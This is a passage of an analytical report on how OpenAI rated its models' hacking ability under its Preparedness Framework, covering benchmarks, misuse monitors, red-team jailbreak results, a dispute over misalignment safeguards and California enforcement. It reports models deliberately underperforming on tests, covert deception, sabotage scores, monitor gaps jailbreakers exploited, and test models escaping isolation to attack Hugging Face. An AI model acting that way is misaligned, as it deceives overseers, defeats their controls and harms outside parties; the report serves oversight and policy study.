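A gap that small could easily be luck. Suppose both models had the same true success rate, about 89%, and every attempt was independent. The standard deviation would be √(102 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 3.2, for each model's number of successes, and about 4.5 for the difference between the two models. The newer model would then come out at least three successes ahead about 29% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks the skill to exploit a particular flaw will fail all three runs on it. Luck therefore matters less than the calculation suggests, but OpenAI did not publish the results for each flaw, so outsiders can't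 tell how much less.

OpenAI called the two models' performance comparable and claimed only "slightly less propensity for errors". It also dropped its December warning about occasional mistakes after passing a model that failed about one attempt in ten.

A later result suggests that GPT-5.2-Codex missed the pass mark narrowly. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, and treated it as High for the same reason as GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored lower on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.3-Codex but still met every canary threshold. If the pass mark had not changed since December, GPT-5.4 Thinking must have succeeded in 90 or 91 attempts, and GPT-5.2-Codex, with 89, fell short by one or two.

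OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February because it could not rule High out. By that standard, falling short by one or two attempts was a weak reason to rule High out for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. However, any pass mark produces near misses, and SAG also considered other evidence about GPT-5.2-Codex.

### The jump on Cyber Range

Cyber Range provides better evidence that the new model was more capable. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five. No earlier model had passed the other three, and OpenAI singled those out as "meaningful capability jumps":

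- In Binary Exploitation, the model had to notice for itself that a server was running modified software, and then find and exploit the flaw in it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them essential technical details.
- In Medium Command and Control, it had to keep control of a computer over an unreliable connection, which took patience and much trial and error.
- In Firewall Evasion, it had to use a flaw that had become public in 2025. OpenAI had designed the scenario for a model that could look the flaw up online, but GPT-5.3-Codex found it by probing the system, without browsing.

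The first and third of these results bear on the exploit route to High, since the model found flaws that nobody had described to it. The second bears on whether the model can sustain a long operation. However, the model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass each test, and OpenAI did not say how often it succeeded. GPT-5.4 Thinking later failed Firewall Evasion and scored 11 of 15 overall.

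GPT-5.3-Codex also found unintended shortcuts in two scenarios, where a logging service exposed secrets that helped it reach its goal. OpenAI closed the gaps and ran both scenarios again. The model then solved HTTPS Oracle in the intended way but failed EDR Evasion, in which it had to avoid setting off a network's defences. In December, OpenAI had given GPT-5.2-Codex a full pass for a shortcut. By that standard, GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed 13 scenarios.

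### Which model solved Leaked Token?

The system card contradicts itself about Leaked Token, one of the scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex failed. In its table, GPT-5.2-Codex passed the scenario and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed it, but below the table OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it.

The table is almost certainly right. In the December card, OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex the first model to solve Leaked Token. Counting that pass, the model solved 8 of 15 scenarios, which matches the 53% rate in the February card. Without it, the rate would be 47%.

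The mistake does not affect the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex's failure in this scenario is also not evidence that it was worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at this kind of attack, because it faced a harder version. GPT-5.2-Codex had used the shortcut mentioned above, and OpenAI removed that shortcut before testing the newer model.

### The evidence against High

GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios: Leaked Token, EDR Evasion and CA/DNS Hijacking, which involves taking over parts of a network's infrastructure. EDR Evasion matters most for the rating because a "reasonably hardened" company would presumably have some system for detecting intruders, and this scenario most directly tested whether the model could get past one. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still failed "the hardest defense-evasion and infrastructure-focused scenarios".

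Irregular's results gave less support for a High rating. The model completed none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular reported that the model often made a promising start, for example by identifying a plausible way in, but could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong, both of which are needed to automate a whole operation.

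On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks, slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and about the same at avoiding detection. It did not beat the general-purpose GPT-5.2 in any of the three areas. Irregular concluded that the new model was "materially similar" to both predecessors, neither of which OpenAI had treated as High.

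These comparisons are rough, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding program and the two older models in Irregular's own software. Scores also varied widely between rounds of testing. GPT-5.2 scored 73% at avoiding detection in December and 53% when Irregular retested it for the February comparison. A change in the software or the choice of challenges could therefore hide a real improvement or make it look as if there was one.

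Irregular described High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds can trigger. On this view, the rating reflects how carefully OpenAI chose to release the model and does not establish what the model can do. Irregular's description fits OpenAI's explanation better than Altman's post does.

Irregular's later results made the precaution look more reasonable. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, although it succeeded in only 11% of attempts on average. OpenAI said the model closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex on the company's own tests. Either the newer model had improved in a way OpenAI's tests did not capture, or Irregular's earlier tests had not brought out everything GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

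### New bugs in real software

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, provided evidence for treating the model as High. Its security experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and closed-source software, and planned to report them to the developers. All the other tests used practice systems or flaws that were already public.

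CAISI also observed that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours and was still getting new results after processing 50 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Irregular had the model condense its notes every 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 50 million tokens would fill 500 context windows. In November, OpenAI had allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten windows per task. OpenAI did not say how many it allowed in February, but if the limit was similar, its tests may have missed what the model could do with more time.

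The finding still does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High. OpenAI did not say how many bugs CAISI found, how serious they were, whether the model had turned any into a working exploit, or how much the experts had guided it. Andrew MacPherson had found new flaws in React with the help of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so this kind of discovery does not by itself distinguish GPT-5.3-Codex from models below High.

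### Did the model meet the 2025 definition?

The evidence for the operations route is weak. None of the Cyber Range networks represented a hardened target, and the model failed both EDR Evasion and CyScenarioBench.

The exploit route looks more promising, but neither an ordinary nor a narrow reading of its wording gives a clear reason to put GPT-5.3-Codex above the threshold and GPT-5.2-Codex below it. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited real critical-severity flaws in about nine attempts out of ten, without a description of the flaw or access to the source code. In ordinary language, that is close to "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", but GPT-5.2-Codex did nearly as well and would have qualified too. OpenAI reads the phrase more narrowly and considers flaws in web applications to be of limited relevance.

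The general criterion, whether the model removes a bottleneck, is even harder to apply because none of the published tests measured it. Irregular thought the model eased bottlenecks mainly in well-defined work on finding and exploiting flaws, and expected less benefit in real operations where attackers must stay undetected.

### Would it have met the 2023 wording?

Probably not, judging by the published evidence. Both routes in the 2023 definition called for a high-value exploit against a hardened target, and OpenAI reported none:

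- The CVE-Bench flaws are real but fairly easy to exploit, so finding them is closer to the cheap abilities that OpenAI set aside in 2023.
- The modified program in Binary Exploitation took real skill to attack, but OpenAI had built the flaw into a practice network. It was not a scarce exploit for something like an up-to-date phone.
- CAISI's bugs could be the exception. If the model had independently built an exploit for a serious flaw in a well-defended product, it would have met the 2023 wording, but OpenAI disclosed too little to tell.

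The 2023 operations route allowed the model to rely on a human plan, which might have made up for its weakness in long-range planning, but it would still have needed a high-value exploit. The model would almost certainly have reached Medium, because Irregular found that it gave moderately skilled operators a "notable performance boost".

None of this proves that the model was below the 2023 threshold. OpenAI reported no test against a hardened target, so it had no direct evidence either way.

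### Did the rewording or the precautionary rule matter more?

The precautionary rule mattered more for GPT-5.3-Codex. The table shows the likely result under each wording, first if OpenAI had required proof that the model was High, and then if it had treated the model as High unless it could rule that out.

| Wording | High only if proven | High unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Not High | High on the February tests, but perhaps not on harder ones |
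| April 2025 | Not High, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence | High, as OpenAI decided |

OpenAI would not have treated the model as High under either wording if it had required proof, so the new definition alone was not enough to produce the rating.

The 2025 definition may still have contributed by shaping the tests. OpenAI derived its three skills from past attacks that followed the two routes in that definition. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI might also have required a High model to pass a test against a hardened target, such as a fully updated phone. The 2025 wording gave it less reason to insist on such a hard test. GPT-5.3-Codex might well have failed one, and under the precautionary rule OpenAI could then have ruled High out.

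A critic could also argue that the definition's wording alone required OpenAI to rate GPT-5.2-Codex High in December, because the CVE-Bench results already satisfied the exploit route in its ordinary sense. The argument fails under OpenAI's narrower reading of "operationally relevant", but that reading appears in its system cards, not in the framework.

Version 2 also made it easier to rate a model High as a precaution, because a High rating no longer delays a launch until the score falls. OpenAI therefore had much less reason to require proof that a model had reached the threshold before treating it as High.

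### The precedent in biology

OpenAI had already used the same approach in biology. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in that category, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point to the press, and that another employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards.

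OpenAI's reasoning for ChatGPT Agent was different, however. It said that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. It did not say that ChatGPT Agent had passed a full set of tests. The test results were mixed. ChatGPT Agent scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory procedures, and no better than earlier models at solving practical problems in virology. It did improve at questions that required information from several sources, correctly answering four of ten very hard ones, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

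OpenAI was thus more cautious in biology than in cybersecurity. If it had applied its reasoning about biology to cybersecurity, it would probably have treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High, since that model had improved on a strong predecessor and OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI has not explained the difference, but it may be partly due to the concern for legitimate defenders that the company expressed in December.

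OpenAI treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as High in biology as a precaution, mainly to prepare the company for stronger versions. In March 2026 it concluded that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High", though it kept the rating for its later and more capable models. It cited a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including GPT-5 in the later part of the study. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. A broader estimate put the benefit of AI at about 1.4 times, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 included 1, meaning no benefit.

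Researchers could run a similar trial of how much a model helps people hack, but the cyber threshold doesn't specify a type of user or a baseline. OpenAI would first have to choose both and decide how large an advantage counts as removing a bottleneck.

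## What did the first High rating oblige OpenAI to do, and did it comply?

Once OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, version 2 required it to protect the model from theft, guard against public misuse, guard against the model acting harmfully on its own inside the company, and help improve cyberdefence. OpenAI reported work on all four, but conceded that its monitoring of the model inside the company would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report. It argued that version 2 did not require such safeguards for this model. The text of version 2 mostly contradicts that argument, so OpenAI probably broke its own policy, although no court or regulator has publicly ruled on this.

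### The four requirements

| Requirement at High in cybersecurity | When it applies | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | During development | Access limits, hardened infrastructure, checks on outgoing data, monitoring |
| Safeguards against misuse | External deployment | Refusal training, a monitor, account enforcement, identity checks |
| Safeguards against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that reviews the model's actions afterwards |
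| Better cyberdefence policies and tools | Not stated | Free code scanning for some open-source projects, work with other developers on threat models |

Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for High. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer. The requirements for biology cover security and misuse, and those for AI self-improvement cover only security. OpenAI had treated models as High in biology since July 2025, so it already needed High-standard security and had experience building misuse safeguards, but the misalignment requirement was new.

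OpenAI described its security only briefly. It did not go through the practices listed in version 2 or report the result of an outside audit. It also apparently reused an older passage, since it mentioned protecting the model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from the previous July. Outsiders therefore have little to check, though this is not evidence that OpenAI's security was poor.

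### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI sorted hacking requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as a student's question about how a known flaw works, have a legitimate or educational purpose but could help an attacker. High-risk dual-use requests involve complex exploitation, large-scale scanning or an AI agent searching for flaws. Harmful actions include writing working malware or stealing passwords from someone else's system.

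OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk requests in full, to answer high-risk ones as helpfully as it could without the dangerous detail, and to refuse harmful actions or steer the user away from them.

A two-stage monitor checked conversations as they happened. A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model, the Safety Reasoner, sorted it into one of the three groups. OpenAI could then block the content, send the user's traffic to a less capable model, or count the incident against the account.

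OpenAI based account enforcement on a running record for each user. Flagged sessions led to automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. It could then warn, suspend or ban users, or restrict their access to advanced hacking abilities.

The fourth layer was Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave security professionals high-risk dual-use help once they had verified their identity. It covered work such as penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission) and reverse-engineering malware. OpenAI still monitored members and could remove their access if they often requested harmful actions.

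OpenAI said logged-in users would have the advanced abilities by default, and only those who used high-risk functions "frequently" would have to verify their identity. It did not define "frequently". An attacker who needed only one exploit might therefore never be asked for identification.

OpenAI also limited the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, but that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies' software use a model automatically and on a large scale.

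### How reliable was the monitor?

OpenAI reported the monitor's recall, which is the share of dangerous messages it flags, and its precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous.

| Part of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Over 90% | Not given |
| Safety Reasoner, on users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety Reasoner, on the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

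For every 100 dangerous responses in the test, the Safety Reasoner flagged about 89, along with about 280 responses that did not belong in the dangerous groups. OpenAI said it had accepted many false alarms to catch more dangerous messages, but the Safety Reasoner still missed more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts.

OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high and low risk, so recall on ordinary traffic may well be better. Precision is harder to predict because real traffic contains more obviously harmless messages, which are easy to clear, but dangerous messages are much rarer, so even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm the reviewers.

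The Safety Reasoner also checked only the messages that the topic classifier passed on. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of messages about cybersecurity, so up to a tenth could go unchecked. The share may be smaller for dangerous messages, which may be easier to recognise as being about hacking, but OpenAI did not report how many of them the two stages catch together.

### What the red teams found

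OpenAI had red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spend 3,526 hours testing the Safety Reasoner in two campaigns. One campaign looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The other looked for individual messages the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a separate test.

| Test | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
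| Universal jailbreaks | 1,375 | 21 submissions, of which 6 were complete jailbreaks and 14 partial |
| Individual misses | 2,151 | 279 reports, of which experts confirmed 132 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 10 | 1 universal jailbreak |

A complete jailbreak worked on all six of OpenAI's test requests, and a partial one on at least four. OpenAI concluded that the Safety Reasoner "still requires iterative hardening" but that none of the jailbreaks should stop the launch. It planned to fix the gaps afterwards.

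The two campaigns tested the monitor with earlier models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought using the new model would probably not have changed the results much.

### Why OpenAI accepted the remaining risk

SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave three main reasons. It expected new universal jailbreaks to be hard to find and its monitoring to catch people who used them. It also expected to fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly after learning of them through its bug bounty, which pays people who report them.

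The red-team results only partly support the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find. OpenAI's own teams spent about 229 hours on each complete jailbreak, which would deter a casual user. But the British testers needed only about ten hours, and OpenAI noticed that its more skilled teams succeeded faster. The framework is meant to prevent harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an attacker capable of causing that much harm would presumably be skilled and able to spend ten hours on a jailbreak.

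The claim about detection has a different weakness. The red teams were trying to get past the Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI also uses to flag sessions for enforcement. An attacker who gets past it may therefore escape both the block and the investigation. OpenAI has other ways to notice abuse, including intelligence about known hacking groups and patterns in an account's behaviour over time, but it did not say how often these work when the Safety Reasoner fails, or how long they take.

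Both figures would have helped, because version 2 lists the speed of enforcement and the time taken to fix a known jailbreak as possible measures of whether safeguards work. The public card summarized an internal Safeguards Report, so SAG may have seen such figures.

OpenAI acknowledged other remaining risks. False alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker, a criminal could pass the identity check, and a banned user could return under a new name. Attackers might also benefit from answers that OpenAI classed as low-risk, a problem it called under-studied.

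On misuse, OpenAI took the procedural steps that version 2 required. It identified the threats, built and tested several safeguards, obtained SAG's finding and published a summary. Without a numerical standard, outsiders cannot determine whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What OpenAI had in place against misalignment

OpenAI said its cybersecurity work had so far concentrated on misuse. It had been monitoring internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard software, but it was asynchronous. Because it reviewed actions after the model had taken them, it could reveal patterns of bad behavior but could not stop an action in progress. OpenAI therefore wrote that the monitoring did not protect against harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

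In a note to the same passage, OpenAI explained why it had released the model anyway. It had "recently realized" that version 2 was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards before wide internal use of any model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning sustained harmful action without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

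The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, rejected the explanation and alleged that OpenAI had released a High model without safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case.

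An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including SAG.

### What the framework's text requires

Four passages of version 2 bear on the dispute, and OpenAI's reading fits only some of them.

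In the safeguard column of its table of thresholds, OpenAI wrote that High in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and safeguards against misuse "for external deployment". Because OpenAI put these conditions in the column, it would have been the obvious place for a condition about autonomy, but OpenAI did not mention autonomy there.

The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column, beside the safeguard column, in OpenAI's description of the threat that a highly autonomous model could pose to its own controls. This placement is the best evidence for OpenAI's reading. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably answers a risk listed beside it, and the only listed risk that concerns misalignment depends on autonomy. But a rule can be broader than the danger that prompted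 it. For example, a factory may require hard hats everywhere because objects fall in one part of the building.

OpenAI listed long-range autonomy in a separate table of abilities it was still researching. The listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not the model had this ability. It would also have covered the OpenAI models rated High in biology, which suggests that OpenAI did not read it that way.

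The entry may instead apply only once OpenAI has found long-range autonomy in a model. A neighbouring entry, about models that undermine their safeguards, refers to "the discovered capability", so the table may list responses to capabilities OpenAI has already found. But this reading also causes a problem for OpenAI, because if the entry already requires a misalignment report for any High model with long-range autonomy, the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds almost nothing unless it also covers models without that autonomy.

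Appendix C of version 2 lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. Version 2 therefore provides for a High model that lacks autonomy, but OpenAI still has to assess the safeguards and make the argument as part of that assessment. If the argument is good enough, OpenAI may need no other argument.

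Taken together, the passages favour the critics. On the simplest reading that gives each passage a purpose, OpenAI must assess the risk of misalignment before using a High cyber model widely inside the company, and may argue in that assessment that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI may sincerely have intended something narrower, but it did not write that into the requirement.

If OpenAI could prove that a model lacked autonomy, the two readings would lead to nearly the same result: OpenAI would write a report making that one argument, and SAG could accept it. When nobody is sure, OpenAI has to show on the critics' reading that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous, whereas on its own reading it can go ahead as long as it has no evidence that the model is.

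OpenAI could also have argued in its defence that its internal use of the model was not "large-scale", a term that Version 2 does not define. It did not do so, and its description of a "large-scale monitoring system" for internal Codex use would have made the argument awkward.

### Could OpenAI show that the model lacked autonomy?

OpenAI said it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no settled score at which a model would count as having it. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Appendix C calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy itself, so proxies would have been weak support for a formal argument.

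Other evidence was mixed. The model had failed every long attack in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which supports OpenAI. But US government testers had seen it make progress for tens of hours, and in the same system card OpenAI credited it with "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the Cyber Range. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, though a model can do that and still be unable to carry out a severe cyberattack alone.

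More seriously, OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of that ability. The two abilities overlap heavily, since OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a model carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

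OpenAI could also have argued, as Appendix C allows, that the model was not inclined to cause harm. It thought its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on knowledge tests, in some cases after reasoning about how to avoid restrictions on its release.

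Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 when told to sabotage the training of another model, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that "rely primarily on inability", which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making in its defence. The tasks were short and ran in a sealed-off environment, so they did not show that the model could sabotage real research undetected.

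OpenAI therefore had some material for a misalignment report, but it did not say that it had written one. It had also conceded that its internal monitoring, a main part of the evidence, was not good enough.

### The allegation under California law

The dispute had legal consequences because of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about whether they are following it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

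SB 53 lets a company decide most of what its framework contains, so whether OpenAI had broken the law could depend on the meaning of a few words in its table. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own rules. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

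The legal argument also depends on which framework SB 53 covers. The law binds a company to the framework that the company publishes under it, and the Midas Project took that to be the Preparedness Framework. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published only in May, as the document the law requires. That leaves some doubt about whether the law covered the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not raise this as a defence in February. Its spokesperson argued instead that the company had followed that framework.

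In the new document, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations, because OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since the document came out. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, and that the law does not provide for independent checks on whether developers follow their frameworks. In this case OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged that it did not apply to the model, and outsiders could object only after the release.

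### What the attorney general did

California's attorney general has not announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The California Attorney General's Office did act later, over a different event. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the attack also revived the dispute about misalignment safeguards.

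California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

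Some of the allegations still resemble the Midas Project's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, OpenAI's internal monitoring still had serious gaps five months after it had called that monitoring inadequate for a Safeguards Report. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

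## How far above High is the Critical threshold?

Critical requires much more hacking ability than High, but OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in under seven months. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model called Astra, and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The 2025 rewording probably made that rating come sooner, because it also lowered the Critical threshold.

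### The two definitions of Critical

Both versions of the framework give two routes to Critical, and a model needs to meet only one.

| Part of the definition | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the exploit route | Working zero-day exploits of all severity levels, without human intervention | The same |
| Targets on the exploit route | All software projects | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
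| Operations route | Devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | The same |

Taken literally, the exploit route set by OpenAI (2023) was almost impossible to complete, because some programs may have no exploitable flaw. A model that could break into every phone, browser and bank, but not one small, carefully checked operating system, would have stayed at High. Testers also could never have confirmed that a model passed, since they would have had to try it on every program in existence.

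The 2025 wording replaced "all" with "many". Suppose there are 100 hardened critical systems and a model can break into 20 of them. Under the 2023 wording, the model would fall far short of Critical by this route, but under the 2025 wording, an assessor could reasonably call 20 "many". Some of OpenAI's edits to High raised that threshold and others lowered it, but this edit could only lower the Critical threshold, because a model that can exploit all software can also exploit many hardened systems.

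The edit also brought Critical closer to the 2023 definition of High, and closer still to OpenAI's December 2025 description of High. The main remaining difference was that High involved one well-defended system, while Critical involved many. A model that can break into one hardened browser may need only more computing time to break into the next, but it might still fail against a power station's controls, which run on different software.

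Under the 2023 wording, a model could have kept getting better at finding exploits for years and remained High, unless it reached Critical by the operations route. The 2025 wording gave High an upper limit that a model could reach. That limit matters because a High model needs safeguards before release, but a Critical one needs them during development. The policy, as quoted by Nolan, is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The sooner a model reaches Critical, the less time OpenAI has to work out what that standard should be.

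### What High covered between February and July

OpenAI continued to treat new models as High, from GPT-5.4 Thinking in March to GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest release at the time of the July breach described below. The models changed a great deal over that period, most clearly in their results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the figures for the last two models.

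| Model | OpenAI's rating | Challenges solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 6 of 10 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The number of challenges fell from 11 to 10, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the same High rating covered both a model that could not finish any of the long attacks and one that could finish most of them at least once.

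### Had OpenAI already reached Critical in July?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test with reduced safeguards, at least one of them unreleased, escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Several experts thought this met the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said a plain reading would suggest so. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, was less definite, saying that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the breach did not cross it.

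OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

The experts' case is fairly weak on the exploit route. The models had broken out of one company's test environment and into another company, which falls well short of "many" critical systems. Johnston himself said the words "of all severity levels" might require the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's kernel, and that it was unclear whether the models had used any.

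The case is stronger for the operations route, which neither doubt affects. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had devised the plan themselves, with even less direction than the definition allows. It remains unclear whether the plan was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and OpenAI's definition doesn't settle either question.

OpenAI's later statements imply that it disagreed with these experts. On 7 August it said that Astra was not involved in the breach, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. The unreleased model involved in the breach had therefore not been rated Critical, and OpenAI did not explain why in either statement.

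### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI made the announcement on 7 August, a day after it reached its conclusion about Astra and almost exactly six months after the first High rating. It used nearly the same words as in February but did not announce a rating. It still acted much as if Astra were Critical, pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

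Twenty-five days later OpenAI went further and said that Astra "meets" the threshold. It had never said that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold. It made the stronger claim about Astra because it had now run a model against real, well-defended software in a laboratory.

In these tests OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. This took 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

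The experts intervened once, when they asked Astra to adapt the browser attack. They told it what to do next but not how to do it, so this seems a small departure from "without human intervention".

OpenAI's automated tests pointed the same way, with some complications:

- On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, since the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.
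- OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

Irregular's results are less consistent with the rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have given the model less time or defined "hardened" more strictly.

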